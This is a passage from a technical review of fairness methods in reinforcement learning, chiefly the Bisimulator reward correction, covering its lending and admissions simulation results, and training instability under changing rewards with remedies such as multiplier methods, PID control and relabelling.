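They demonstrated the danger in a simulated pole-balancing task by cutting the range of angles that earns a reward to 1% of its usual size. An existing bisimulation method failed as the numbers in its internal descriptions exploded, while an ordinary algorithm without bisimulation solved the task. Limiting the size of those numbers fixed the problem. Explosion is less of a concern than collapse for the Bisimulator, because it doesn't learn internal descriptions the way the existing method does, and it deliberately reduces the differences in reward that the policy learns from.

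### What the bank's reward leaves out

Even a small gap between groups in the original reward would be weak evidence of fairness in lending because, as Blandin and Kash point out, a default costs the lender and the borrower different amounts. Satija and colleagues give applicants a separate reward, but the Bisimulator does not.

In the lending simulation, the bank expects to earn nothing from an applicant with a score of 3, whether it approves or refuses the loan. The reward part of the metric therefore doesn't distinguish an applicant who gets such a loan from one who is turned away. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a general problem of this kind, in which the metric can't represent certain situations because its definition of the reward gap is imprecise. The paper also criticises the metric's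 use of preset weights for differences in rewards and in later states.

### Can the method ignore what happens next?

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also tested a reward-only version, which skips step 4 and doesn't try to reduce the dynamics loss. This version can equalize rewards between groups even when their long-term values differ greatly. Suppose the corrected reward is 1 for each decision about a high scorer and 0 for each decision about a low scorer. If a batch contains equal numbers of these two kinds of decision in each group, all the matched pairs have equal rewards and the reward loss is zero. But suppose people in group 1 keep their scores, while high scorers in group 2 permanently become low scorers after one decision. With γ at 0.9, a high scorer's value is 10 in group 1 and 1 in group 2.

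Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proved a bound that would rule this out. The distance between any two states can't exceed the largest difference in average reward between any two states, divided by 1 − γ. If no two states differed in average reward by more than 0.01, then with γ at 0.99 no two states could differ in value by more than 1. This holds however the groups' futures differ, but it requires small reward gaps between all states, including those within one group, and the reward loss covers only the matched pairs.

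Chi and colleagues derived a bound on the return gap that has three parts: the difference between the groups' rewards, the difference between the policies applied to them, and the difference in how often they visit each state. Their method aims to reduce the third. It assumes that the rewards are similar and trains a separate network for each group to process the state, so that the decision system receives similar inputs from both groups. It adjusts only the network of the group with the higher return, to avoid harming the other group.

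The reward-only version may have a simpler justification that doesn't need the metric. A group's return equals its average reward divided by 1 − γ, if the average weights each state by how often the group visits it and discounts later visits. If the matched pairs followed those proportions, equal rewards would mean equal returns, at least in the corrected reward. In the example above, later batches would contain more and more low scorers from group 2, and the loss would rise. But a batch of 512 decisions covers only about a twentieth of a lending episode, so the correction always responds to recent conditions rather than to the whole future.

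The future also matters less in the lending simulation than the theory assumes. The definition of fairness treats each group as dealing with the decision-maker separately, and the theorem assumes that group membership stays the same from one step to the next. In the simulation, the next applicant is drawn at random from either group, so almost the same future follows any two applicants, and their values differ mainly by the immediate reward. This helps explain why leaving out the dynamics loss did so little harm, but it also means that a group's "return" in this setting is a poor measure of how its members fare over time.

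### Comparing single decisions

The metric uses each state's average reward under the policy, but the software compares single decisions. Suppose the bank approves half of the applicants with a score of 6. Two such applicants have identical prospects, so the distance between them should be zero. But in half of all pairs the bank approves one and refuses the other, so their expected rewards differ by 0.6, and the average difference is 0.3. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) identifies this bias in an earlier bisimulation method, where a state's distance from itself is not zero. It proposes using the same random numbers for both states, so that identical states always receive identical actions.

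In the Bisimulator, this bias would push the correction towards making approval and refusal equally rewarding, a step towards collapse. The bias disappears once the policy is deterministic, so that everyone in the same state gets the same decision.

A final difficulty is that the metric is defined for a single policy, but training keeps changing the policy. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* proves a limit on how much the metric can change when the policy changes by a given amount. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved convergence for methods in which the metric and the policy depend on each other.

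### Results in the lending simulation

The method did very well in tests despite these gaps in the theory. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues ran each method with 10 random seeds and evaluated every trained policy over 5 episodes. They also tuned the competing methods' settings, which made those methods perform better than their original versions. In the "hidden trait" columns, repayment also depends on conscientiousness.

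| Method | Profit | Recall gap | Credit gap | Profit, hidden trait | Recall gap, hidden trait | Credit gap, hidden trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO + Bisimulator | 3,583 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 2,116 | 0.00 | 1.55 |
| PPO + Bisimulator, reward only | 3,568 | 0.00 | 2.22 | 2,082 | 0.00 | 1.52 |
| DQN + Bisimulator | 3,547 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 2,086 | 0.01 | 1.55 |
| DQN + Bisimulator, reward only | 3,590 | 0.01 | 2.21 | 2,128 | 0.01 | 1.52 |
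| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 0.02 | 2.28 | 2,111 | 0.00 | 1.52 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3,440 | 0.25 | 2.52 | 2,008 | 0.15 | 1.70 |
| A-PPO | 3,366 | 0.06 | 2.31 | 1,916 | 0.05 | 1.82 |
| PPO | 3,869 | 0.54 | 3.02 | 2,013 | 0.60 | 2.54 |
| DQN | 3,849 | 0.56 | 3.05 | 2,131 | 0.49 | 2.47 |
| Profit-maximising classifier | 3,671 | 0.60 | 3.08 | 1,840 | 0.62 | 2.56 |
| Classifier with equal recall | 3,794 | 0.10 | 2.71 | 1,972 | 0.09 | 2.24 |

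In the standard version, the reward-only Bisimulator removed the recall gap but earned the bank about 8% less profit than plain PPO. With the hidden trait, fairness cost the bank almost no profit, and the full Bisimulator earned slightly more than PPO, though the margins of error overlap.

The recall figures suggest that these gaps can be explained by the bank approving nearly every application. With PPO, the Bisimulator reached a recall of 1.00 in both groups, the same as a bank that approves everyone. In the standard version, even applicants with a score of 1 repay 30% of the time, and the bank can't tell which of them will repay, so it can't reach such a high recall without lending to nearly all of them. If a reported recall of 1.00 means at least 99.5%, the repayment rates imply that the bank refused little more than 1% of applicants.

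The published tables do not include a bank that approves everyone, but by this calculation it would have matched the Bisimulator's recall and earned roughly the same profit. The leading methods, ELBERT-PO and all four versions of the Bisimulator, also had nearly the same profit, recall and credit gap, as they would if they had all learned to approve almost everyone.

A much simpler reward, with a bonus slightly above 0.4 for every approval regardless of group, could produce that policy. The standard lending results therefore show that a learned correction can produce a policy with equal recall, but not that the correction needs to be learned or to depend on group membership.

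The simulation is also unusually favorable to generous lending. Its repayment rates imply that if people kept applying indefinitely and the bank approved every application, about 80% of each group would have the top score at any one time. Borrowers at the lowest score can't fall further, so repeated loans eventually raise their scores. Each person applies only about ten times per episode, which is too few to close the credit gap but enough to reduce it from about 3.0 to 2.2.

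### Why the correction might lead to approving everyone

The theory doesn't predict this outcome, so any explanation is partly conjecture. Early in training, the policy approves and refuses applicants in both groups roughly at random. The matched applicants from group 2 have lower scores, so loans to them earn less, and gradient descent raises the correction for those loans. With α at 5, a small change in the network's output has a large effect on the reward. Once the reward for approving group 2 applicants rises by more than 0.4 relative to refusing them, the bank approves everyone in that group.

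This would not by itself raise recall in group 1, which rose from 0.95 under plain PPO to 1.00 with the Bisimulator. One possible reason for the rise is that a network that learns to reward loans to low scorers in group 2 also rewards loans to low scorers in group 1. The loss does little to prevent this, because when the bank approved both members of a pair, adding the same bonus to both rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged.

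Training may also settle easily on approving everyone. The bias from comparing single decisions then disappears, because no pair contains one approval and one refusal. Refusing everyone would also remove the bias, but the original reward still favours loans to high scorers. Testing these explanations would require inspecting the learned corrections at each score, separately for approvals and refusals.

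### Changing what the bank observes

In the full version, the software can also alter the scores shown to the bank's system. For each group, it learns how many points a repayment adds to the displayed score and how many a default subtracts. The real score, which determines repayment, still follows the usual rules. The software learned to give group 2 larger increases after repayment and smaller reductions after default, so the gap between the groups' displayed scores became much smaller than the gap between their real scores.

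Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare this to lenders' existing practice of sometimes overriding credit scores. The change made little difference to the results, as the reward-only rows in the table show. But if the displayed score overstates some people's chance of repaying, a bank that wants to spare them loans they can't repay has worse information to go on, a drawback the simulation doesn't show.

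### Two constrained competitors

ELBERT-PO is the strongest of the other fairness methods in these tests. It comes from *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* and penalises the squared difference between the groups' long-term benefit rates, which in lending is the recall gap over an episode. Since no fixed reward per step adds up to such a rate, the method calculates how much each decision would change it and adjusts the advantage accordingly:

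A_fair = A − w Σ (∂h/∂z_g) [A_g^S / D_g − S_g A_g^D / D_g²]

where w is the penalty weight and h is the squared gap. For group g, z_g is the benefit rate, S_g and D_g are total supply and demand, and A_g^S and A_g^D are the advantages of the action for supply and demand. PPO then uses A_fair in place of the ordinary advantage.

Suppose recall is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, and each group's discounted demand is 50 deserving applicants. Approving someone from group 2 with a 40% chance of repaying adds 0.4 to that group's expected supply. The derivative of the squared gap has magnitude 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so with penalty weight w, approving earns w × 0.8 × 0.4 / 50 = 0.0064w more than refusing. The bank loses 0.2 on the loan on average, so it approves only if w is above about 31. When the gap has narrowed to 0.1, the same loan requires a weight above 125. Because the penalty weakens as the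 gap closes, a fixed weight may leave a small gap.

In the original tests of ELBERT-PO, a larger weight reduced the disparity between sites in the attention task, though further increases had less effect. The larger weight slowed learning but slightly increased the final reward. In lending, ELBERT-PO reached a gap of 0.02, 87.5% below plain PPO's, which implies that plain PPO's gap was about 0.16. In the Bisimulator's tests, plain PPO's gap was 0.54. The two studies evidently used different versions of the problem or different settings, so their results are not directly comparable.

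ELBERT-PO also trains more networks. It uses one critic for the reward and two for each group, so ten groups require 21 critics. The Bisimulator keeps the usual critic and adds a correction network. It also works with DQN, while ELBERT-PO can't be attached to DQN directly because it changes the advantage function.

Lagrangian PPO uses a multiplier to enforce a limit on the return gap, following Satija and colleagues. Its recall gap of 0.25 in lending is poor, but the method constrains returns, not recall, so it may have come closer to meeting its constraint than the table suggests. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a margin of error of 0.16 on the recall gap.

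With ten groups, the Bisimulator and ELBERT-PO again reached a recall of 1.00 in every group, with profits of 3,919 and 3,921. The reward-only version earned 3,872. Plain PPO earned 4,128, but its recall averaged 0.76 and differed by 0.55 between the best- and worst-served groups. The results show that the method can handle 45 pairs of groups at once, but again, approving everyone would also produce a recall of 1.00 in every group.

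### College admissions

The other test simulates a college that admits students from a population of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. Test scores run from 1 to 10 and average about 8 in group 1 and 5 in group 2. Applicants can sometimes pay to raise the score the college sees, and group 1 has about twice the budget for this. The chance of succeeding at college rises with the true score, from 0 to 90%. The social burden in the table is the average amount members of a group pay to get admitted.

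| Method | Average return | Recall gap | Social burden, group 1 | Social burden, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO + Bisimulator | 192 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| PPO + Bisimulator, reward only | 191 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| DQN + Bisimulator | 197 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| DQN + Bisimulator, reward only | 197 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| ELBERT-PO | 202 | 0.08 | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 152 | 0.34 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
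| A-PPO | 172 | 0.14 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| PPO | 194 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
| DQN | 197 | 0.72 | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| Accuracy-maximising classifier | 195 | 0.47 | 1.32 | 1.45 |

The Bisimulator appears to remove a very large gap without reducing performance. It again reached a recall of about 1.00 in both groups, which suggests that it admitted almost everyone. According to the paper, the college earns 1 for admitting a student who will succeed, loses 1 for refusing one, and otherwise earns 0. It loses nothing by admitting a student who will fail, so it has no reason to refuse anyone, with or without a fairness correction.

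The published returns do not fit this description. With the stated scores and success rates, admitting everyone would earn about 550 per episode, not 192. Plain PPO also earned as much as the Bisimulator, even though it refused most of the deserving applicants from group 2 and should have lost a point for each. The software probably used a different reward from the one described, or calculated the return differently. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the results can't show how much reward the college gives up for equal recall.

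The social burden is also hard to interpret if the college admits everyone. Applicants then don't need to pay for a higher score, but in the simulation they still do when they have the chance and the money. Under the Bisimulator, group 2 probably paid less than group 1 because it had less to spend.

Lagrangian PPO was erratic here as well. Its average recall was 0.85 in group 1 and 0.79 in group 2, a difference of 0.06, yet the gap between the groups averaged 0.34 across runs. Recall must have been higher for group 1 in some runs and for group 2 in others.

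### Learning without the outcomes of refused applicants

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* lists the Bisimulator among methods that assume the system knows whether every applicant would have succeeded. This criticism seems too broad for the reward-only version in lending. The reward loss uses scores, groups, decisions and profits. The profit from a refusal is zero whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so a real bank could calculate the loss from its own records. However, a penalty on the recall gap needs the outcomes that refused applicants would have had. The college's reward needs them too, because it falls when the college refuses someone who would have succeeded.

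This could be a practical advantage over ELBERT-PO and A-PPO, but to check that the correction had reduced the recall gap, the bank would still need to know which refused applicants would have repaid.

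## Why a reward that changes during training unsettles learning

The Bisimulator's correction changes while the policy is still learning, and so does any penalty whose weight rises and falls with the disparity. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues warn that changing the reward during training may make learning unstable, but they don't explain how. The instability can have several causes, each of which needs a different remedy: value estimates that still reflect the old reward, outdated rewards in stored experience, penalties that depend on decisions the system no longer has access to, or a policy and a reward that keep changing in response to each other.

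### Value estimates that lag behind the reward

If a correction adds 0.1 to the reward at every step from now on, the value of every state rises by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.99. A critic trained on the old reward then underestimates the value of every state by 10. That is a very large error in the lending simulation, where approving an applicant with a score of 5 is worth only about 0.4 more than refusing.

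The error shrinks slowly because each of DQN's targets includes 0.99 times its own estimate for the next state. Even if each update set every estimate equal to its target, the error would shrink by only 1% each time. Halving it would take 69 updates, and reducing it from 10 to 1 would take 229. If the correction changed every 20 updates, the error would shrink by only 18% before the next change.

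During this delay, adding the same amount to every reward can change decisions in the lending simulation, although it should not. Suppose each estimate needs to rise by 10, and the system has refused applicants with a score of 5 more often than it has approved them. Its estimate for refusing them has risen by 5, but its estimate for approving them has risen by only 4.5. Refusing now looks 0.5 better than it should compared with approving. This is more than the 0.4 that a loan earns, so the bank turns away good customers until the two increases even out.

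Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduce the problem by training two critics, one for the reward and one for the cost that a constraint limits. Earlier methods trained a single critic on the combined reward, which is the reward minus a multiplier λ times the cost. For a given policy, the value of the combined reward equals the reward's value minus λ times the cost's value. If the cost is 1 at every step, the cost critic's estimate is 100, so raising λ by 0.1 lowers the combined value by 10 without relearning.

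Separate critics help most when only the weight changes. If the correction itself changes, as it does in the Bisimulator, the critic for the correction becomes outdated, but the critic for the original reward does not.

A large multiplier λ can also make each policy update too big, so Stooke and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. When λ is 9, the reward gets 10% of the weight and the cost gets 90%. The division doesn't change which policy is best.

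### Old rewards in stored experience

DQN also learns from old decisions, whereas PPO discards its experience after each round of updates. Suppose the correction started at zero and is now 0.3 for each loan to group 2. A loan at score 2 now earns 0.1 on average, but the loans stored before the change still show an average loss of 0.2. DQN learns from both, so it keeps refusing these applicants until more than two-thirds of the stored loans at that score have the new reward. Meanwhile, it approves them only when it occasionally chooses at random, so new examples arrive slowly.

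The remedy is relabelling, which means recalculating the stored rewards after the reward changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained simulated robots with a reward model learned from preferences between pairs of short clips, and updated the model whenever new preferences arrived. Earlier work had avoided outdated rewards by using algorithms that learn only from recent experience, but these need much more data. *PEBBLE* kept all the old experience and relabelled it after every update. Relabelling clearly improved performance, averaged over ten runs, when a four-legged robot learned to walk from 1,400 preferences.

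PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, but relabelling stored rewards also suits DQN. It would be easy for a group-dependent correction, because the stored records already contain the score, group, decision and profit. The Bisimulator's pseudocode has no relabelling step, yet its DQN version did about as well as its PPO version, which suggests that outdated rewards did little harm in those tests. Relabelling doesn't update the value estimates, which still take time to adjust to the new reward.

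### Penalties that depend on earlier decisions

A penalty on a running disparity can vary even if its formula and weight never change. In the earlier R-PPO example, the bank loses 0.4 per step when the recall gap is 0.3, but it would lose nothing at a gap of 0.1. If the system observes only the applicant's score and group, it can't distinguish these two situations. A critic trained on both equally often will predict a penalty of 0.2, which is wrong in each case. A Markov decision process requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, but here it also depends on the recall gap.

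Adding the current gap to the state helps, but the gap alone doesn't determine how much a decision will change it. If the bank has accepted 5 of 10 deserving applicants from group 2, accepting another raises recall from 50% to 54.5%. If it has accepted 500 of 1,000, the same decision raises recall only to 50.05%. The state therefore also needs running counts of deserving applicants and accepted deserving applicants in each group, or four extra numbers for two groups. In an episode of fixed length, the time remaining matters too. A real bank would have to estimate the counts of deserving applicants, because they include people it refused.

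Researchers use the same technique for other constraints. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent breaks the constraint. Because the state includes the exact total, modified versions of DQN and soft actor-critic can link a violation more precisely to the decisions that caused it.

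*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks a running total, but it calculates the penalty from a potential Φ. Each decision changes the reward by Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z is the running total before the decision and z′ is the total after it. These terms telescope, so over time they sum to a penalty for the remaining shortfall. The potential is designed to keep the penalty for each decision bounded, whereas an earlier method set the reward to minus infinity once a constraint was broken. Neither paper is about fairness, but the counts used to calculate a recall gap could replace the cost total.

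### A policy and a reward that chase each other

A system can see everything it needs and still fail to settle, because the disparity that sets the reward depends on the policy. Suppose every applicant in a group is marginal, so that approving one costs the bank 0.2 on average. A fairness rule requires the bank to approve at least half of them. The designer adds a bonus of λ for each approval and adjusts it after every round:

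new λ = λ + 0.04 × (0.5 − approval rate)

An approval now earns a reward of λ − 0.2. The policy with the highest reward refuses everyone when λ is below 0.2 and approves everyone when λ is above 0.2, so each update moves λ by 0.02.

| Round | λ | Approval rate | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0% | 0.21 |
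| 6 | 0.21 | 100% | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0% | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 100% | 0.19 |

The pattern of the last two rounds then repeats forever. The average approval rate is 48% after 100 rounds and approaches 50%, but the bank never approves half of the applicants in any round. The finished policy approves everyone if training stops after an even round, and nobody if it stops one round later. Smaller steps would keep λ closer to 0.2, but the approval rate would still jump between 0% and 100%.

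*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same behaviour in a problem with two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1, the second earns nothing, and the system must choose the second at least 70% of the time. The best policy therefore chooses the first action 30% of the time. Over 1,000 updates, a standard multiplier method kept oscillating around this policy.

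The swings in the lending example are extreme because all the applicants are identical. If expected losses varied smoothly from person to person, a small change in λ would affect only a few decisions, and λ could settle at a value that produced the required rate. But in the seven-score simulation, everyone in a group with the same score is worth the same to the bank, so the decisions for a whole score level can switch at once. Oscillation might help explain why the recall gap under Lagrangian PPO varied so much between runs, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

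### Compromises that no fixed reward can single out

Setting λ to exactly 0.2 would stop the movement without solving the problem. Approving and refusing would then both earn zero, so every policy would be equally good, whether it approved everyone, nobody or half of the applicants at random. DQN couldn't adopt the random policy anyway, because apart from exploration it makes the same decision for everyone in the same state.

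For any fixed reward, at least one of the best policies makes no random choices. If fairness requires a random choice, a fair policy can at most match that policy's reward. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove that for some goals, no fixed reward makes the best policies exactly those that achieve the goal. One such goal is to visit all states and actions as evenly as possible.

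Their results cover goals that are convex functions of how often the system visits each state and takes each action, and a squared shortfall in approvals is such a function. Suppose the bank's total for each applicant is −0.2p − (0.5 − p)², where p is the approval rate. The total is highest when p is 40%. The effective reward for one more approval is

−0.2 + 2(0.5 − p)

This is +0.8 if the bank approves nobody, −1.2 if it approves everybody, and zero if it approves 40%. A bank that always adopted the best policy for the latest reward would again jump between approving nobody and approving everybody.

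Zahavy and colleagues treat training as a game between the policy and a second algorithm that sets the reward. In one version, the second algorithm calculates the reward from the average of all past policies. If the bank starts by refusing everyone, it then alternates between approving and refusing everyone, and its average approval rate over the first five rounds is 0%, 50%, 33%, 50% and 40%. Under suitable conditions, the average policy's distance from the best result shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so halving the distance takes four times as many rounds. For goals that are not convex, the method gives only upper and lower bounds on the best result. A squared recall gap is generally not convex, because recall is a ratio.

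*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to watch two rooms connected by a corridor. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. The best policy chooses each move by a coin toss, which gives each of the three places a third of the robot's time. No fixed bonuses for the rooms can single out this policy. If both bonuses are smaller than the reward for the corridor, the robot spends half its time in the corridor. If one room's bonus is the largest of the three rewards, the robot stays in that room forever. If all three rewards are equal, every policy earns the same reward.

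Their solution keeps adjusting the multipliers after training. The multipliers become part of the state, and the system learns in advance how to act for each combination of values. In use, each multiplier rises while the robot is behind on its time in the corresponding room and falls when it is ahead, so it records the shortfall. In their test, the robot spent an average of a third of its time in the first room, although no single stretch of its behaviour met the target.

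Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the requirements in the long run with probability 1. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size of the multiplier and B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed a requirement. In the lending example, η is 0.04 and B is 0.5, so the bank would lose at most 0.005 per applicant beyond the 0.1 it loses to the compromise.

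Learning the response to every multiplier in advance also avoids a delay. When the researchers instead adjusted the policy a little after each run of ten steps, one multiplier crossed its threshold after about 382,000 runs, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the violations larger.

A lender could use a moving multiplier to lend more freely to a group whenever its approvals fell behind. But two people with identical applications could then get different decisions because they applied in different weeks. A random choice would at least give both the same chance of approval. The limit on fixed rewards matters only for such compromises. If the fair policy approves everyone, a large enough fixed bonus makes it the only optimal policy.

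### Getting one policy that works

The usual guarantee for standard multiplier methods covers a mixture of all the policies produced during training. Lu and colleagues point out that using this mixture means storing every policy and picking one at random. In the lending example, the bank would toss a coin once and then approve either everybody or nobody. Recent research therefore looks for last-iterate convergence, where the final policy is itself close to the best one that meets the constraints.

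Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness, τ times the entropy of the policy, so that the policy changes gradually as λ changes. In the lending example, the best policy under this bonus approves each applicant with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(λ − 0.2)/τ))

With τ at 0.01, the bank approves 27% of applicants when λ is 0.19 and 73% when it is 0.21. Starting from 0.11 with the same update rule, λ settles at 0.20 after six updates, and the bank approves half the applicants. If τ is below 0.005, the policy still reacts too sharply for a step of this size, and the swings continue. This is consistent with the proof by Lu and colleagues, in which the largest safe step shrinks as τ does.

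A larger τ would also make the bank's other decisions more random. With τ at 0.1, the bank would refuse about 2% of applicants with a score of 5 and 12% of those with a score of 4, although both kinds of loan are profitable.

The full algorithm also pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at each update, which steadies it but can leave a small violation. In the two-action problem, the algorithm settled on a policy with almost no loss of reward and no violation. It did the same in two grid worlds with 21 and 25 states.

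In theory, improving accuracy now takes less additional computation than it used to. Halving the error takes about 11 times as much computation under the bound for the version that updates the policy and multiplier once per round, compared with 64 times under the bound in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), which also assumes that training can start in any state. These bounds are upper limits, so either method may need less computation in practice.

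*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the goal of this research as last-iterate guarantees that allow several constraints and don't depend on the number of states and actions. Several earlier guarantees allow only one constraint, but limiting the return gap between two groups takes two, one for each direction, and limiting it between every pair of ten groups takes 90. The guarantees by Lu and colleagues allow several constraints, but only on returns, not on ratios such as recall, and they don't cover policies represented by neural networks.

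### Damping the swings

One remedy is to change the reward more slowly, which gives value estimates time to catch up. Proofs that multiplier methods converge have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy. But Stooke and colleagues point out that the system may then run many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

Their experiments also show that updating the multiplier in smaller steps doesn't always make training steadier. They trained simulated robots to reach goals while limiting contact with hazards. As they increased the multiplier's step size, the swings became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared. But at the largest step sizes, the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

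The standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It reacts late, because the multiplier keeps rising until the violation has ended and falls only after the system has overshot. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with the PID rule that engineers use in many control systems:

λ = K_P × current violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest increase in cost

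The rule keeps λ at or above zero. The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds immediately to a violation and stops as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds when the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit.

A variant of the lending example shows the effect of the proportional term. Suppose the approval rate changes gradually, with each update moving it by five times the corrected reward for an approval (λ − 0.2). The rate starts at 40% and λ starts at 0.2. If λ accumulates 0.04 times each shortfall, as before, the approval rate swings between about 40% and 60% indefinitely. If the designer also adds 0.04 times the current shortfall to λ, the rate peaks at 56%, drops to 47% and then settles at 50%. The proportional term can't help if the policy still jumps from refusing everyone to approving everyone.

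In one of the robot tasks, a proportional term removed most of the swings at a moderate step size while keeping rewards high. Without the proportional term, making the steps 100 times larger also removed the swings, but the robots earned less reward. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced total violation during training for all but the largest step sizes. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting its limit.

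PID control adds two more settings to choose, and the right values depend on the units of the reward. If a bank multiplied all its profits by ten, it would have to multiply the settings by ten too. Stooke and colleagues largely removed this dependence by rescaling the cost's influence on the policy to match the reward's. They also smoothed the measurements, which would matter for fairness because the recall gap in a small batch of applicants can change a lot by chance.

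A designer can also raise the fairness weight on a fixed schedule. The weight then doesn't respond to changes in the policy, and once it stops rising, the value estimates can adjust to the final reward. *FairMarket-RL* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in a simulated market with two sellers and one buyer, comparing market roles rather than demographic groups. After each round of trading, a language model scored fairness to the buyer and fairness between the sellers, and the software added these scores to the traders' rewards. The weight on fairness to the buyer rose from 0 to 1 over the first 20% of training, and the weight on fairness between sellers rose between the 30% and 80% points of training, so that the traders could learn to make a profit first.

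By the end, the two fairness scores averaged 0.88 and 0.87, compared with about 0.35 to 0.40 when both weights stayed at zero. Adding the scores to the reward therefore raised them, but Jadhav and colleagues did not test constant nonzero weights, so the results don't show whether raising the weights gradually helped. The same language model supplied both the training reward and the final scores.

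Their account of the timing is also inconsistent. They attribute a convergence in the sellers' profits at around episode 4,500 to the weight on fairness between sellers reaching its maximum. But with 20,000 training episodes, the stated schedule would have kept that weight at zero until episode 6,000.

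## Learning the correction outside the policy loop

If a changing reward makes learning unstable, a designer can fit the reward correction outside the policy loop, the repeated cycle of acting, collecting rewards and updating the policy. Ways of doing this differ in what the designer holds fixed and for how long.

| Arrangement | What stays fixed | Extra cost | Guarantee | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
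| Alternate between reward and policy | The reward, during each policy update | Small | None for the Bisimulator | The reward and policy keep changing in response to each other |
| Choose the reward by the policy it produces | In theory, the reward, until the policy finishes training | Large | Needs a reward with an unambiguous best policy | The signal is weak when the policy rarely tries an action |
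| Fit the reward once, then freeze it | The reward, for all of policy training | One reward model | Covers the reward model, not necessarily decisions | The reward goes out of date |
| Adjust a finished policy's choices | The original policy | One critic | Covers small changes to the policy | The method can't add actions the policy never takes |

### Alternating between reward and policy

To avoid instability, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues adjust the Bisimulator's correction only between policy updates. The benefit depends on how long the correction stays fixed. The published settings for both PPO and DQN use one reward optimisation step and one policy update per round, so the reward can change before every policy update. A PPO round uses 512 decisions, so over a run of 400,000 decisions the policy could train on about 780 slightly different rewards.

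It is also unclear how much each update changes the correction. The pseudocode sets the correction to the value that minimises the loss, which could change it a lot. But the text describes a gradient-based optimiser, and a single gradient step would change the correction only slightly.

The full version also alters the scores the bank sees. Its settings specify 300 search steps per round, each with newly collected decisions. If each step used 512 decisions, one round would need about 154,000, more than a third of the reported total for a whole run. Either that total leaves out the search or the software doesn't repeat the whole search in every round.

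The paper's experiments don't test whether this schedule helps. They compare the Bisimulator with other fairness methods and with its own reward-only version, but not with a correction learned jointly with the policy. A direct test would vary only the number of policy updates between reward steps, for instance using 1, 10 and 100.

Other features of the training may explain why it was stable. PPO's critic learns from targets that combine its own estimates with many steps of observed rewards. With the published settings, an error caused by a change in the reward could shrink by about 17% per round if the critic matched its targets exactly, compared with 1% per update in the earlier DQN example. The policy's learning rate also falls during training, so later batches of decisions differ less from one another. If the bank approves nearly everyone, as the recall figures suggest, small changes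 in the correction no longer affect its decisions.

### When a correction goes out of date

Keeping the reward fixed for longer gives the critic time to adjust, but the correction can become outdated as the policy changes, because it reflects the decisions of the earlier policy that produced its data. The evidence is weakest for decisions that the earlier policy rarely made.

Suppose 256 of the 512 decisions in a batch are about group 2, and 205 of those are about applicants with a score of 2. The bank approves 2% of these applicants, so the batch contains four such loans and 201 refusals. Each of these loans has a 40% chance of repayment and loses 0.2 on average. Loans to group 1 earn about 0.4 on average, so a correction that equalises the profit from approved loans should add 0.6 to the reward for each loan to group 2.

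With only four loans, the estimate can be badly wrong. There is an 18% chance that at least three of the four borrowers repay. Loans to group 2 then appear to earn at least 0.5 each, more than loans to group 1, so the correction becomes a penalty of at least 0.1 for lending to group 2. If the designer freezes the correction, the bank stops lending to group 2. Refitting it later may not help, because the next batch will contain even fewer loans to that group.

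Random decisions provide more evidence. If the bank made 10% of its decisions at random, the expected number of loans in this example would rise from 4 to 14. The chance that the correction is too small to make lending worthwhile would fall from 18% to about 6%. The ten extra loans would cost the bank about 2 in total, and the bank could expect six of the ten borrowers to default.

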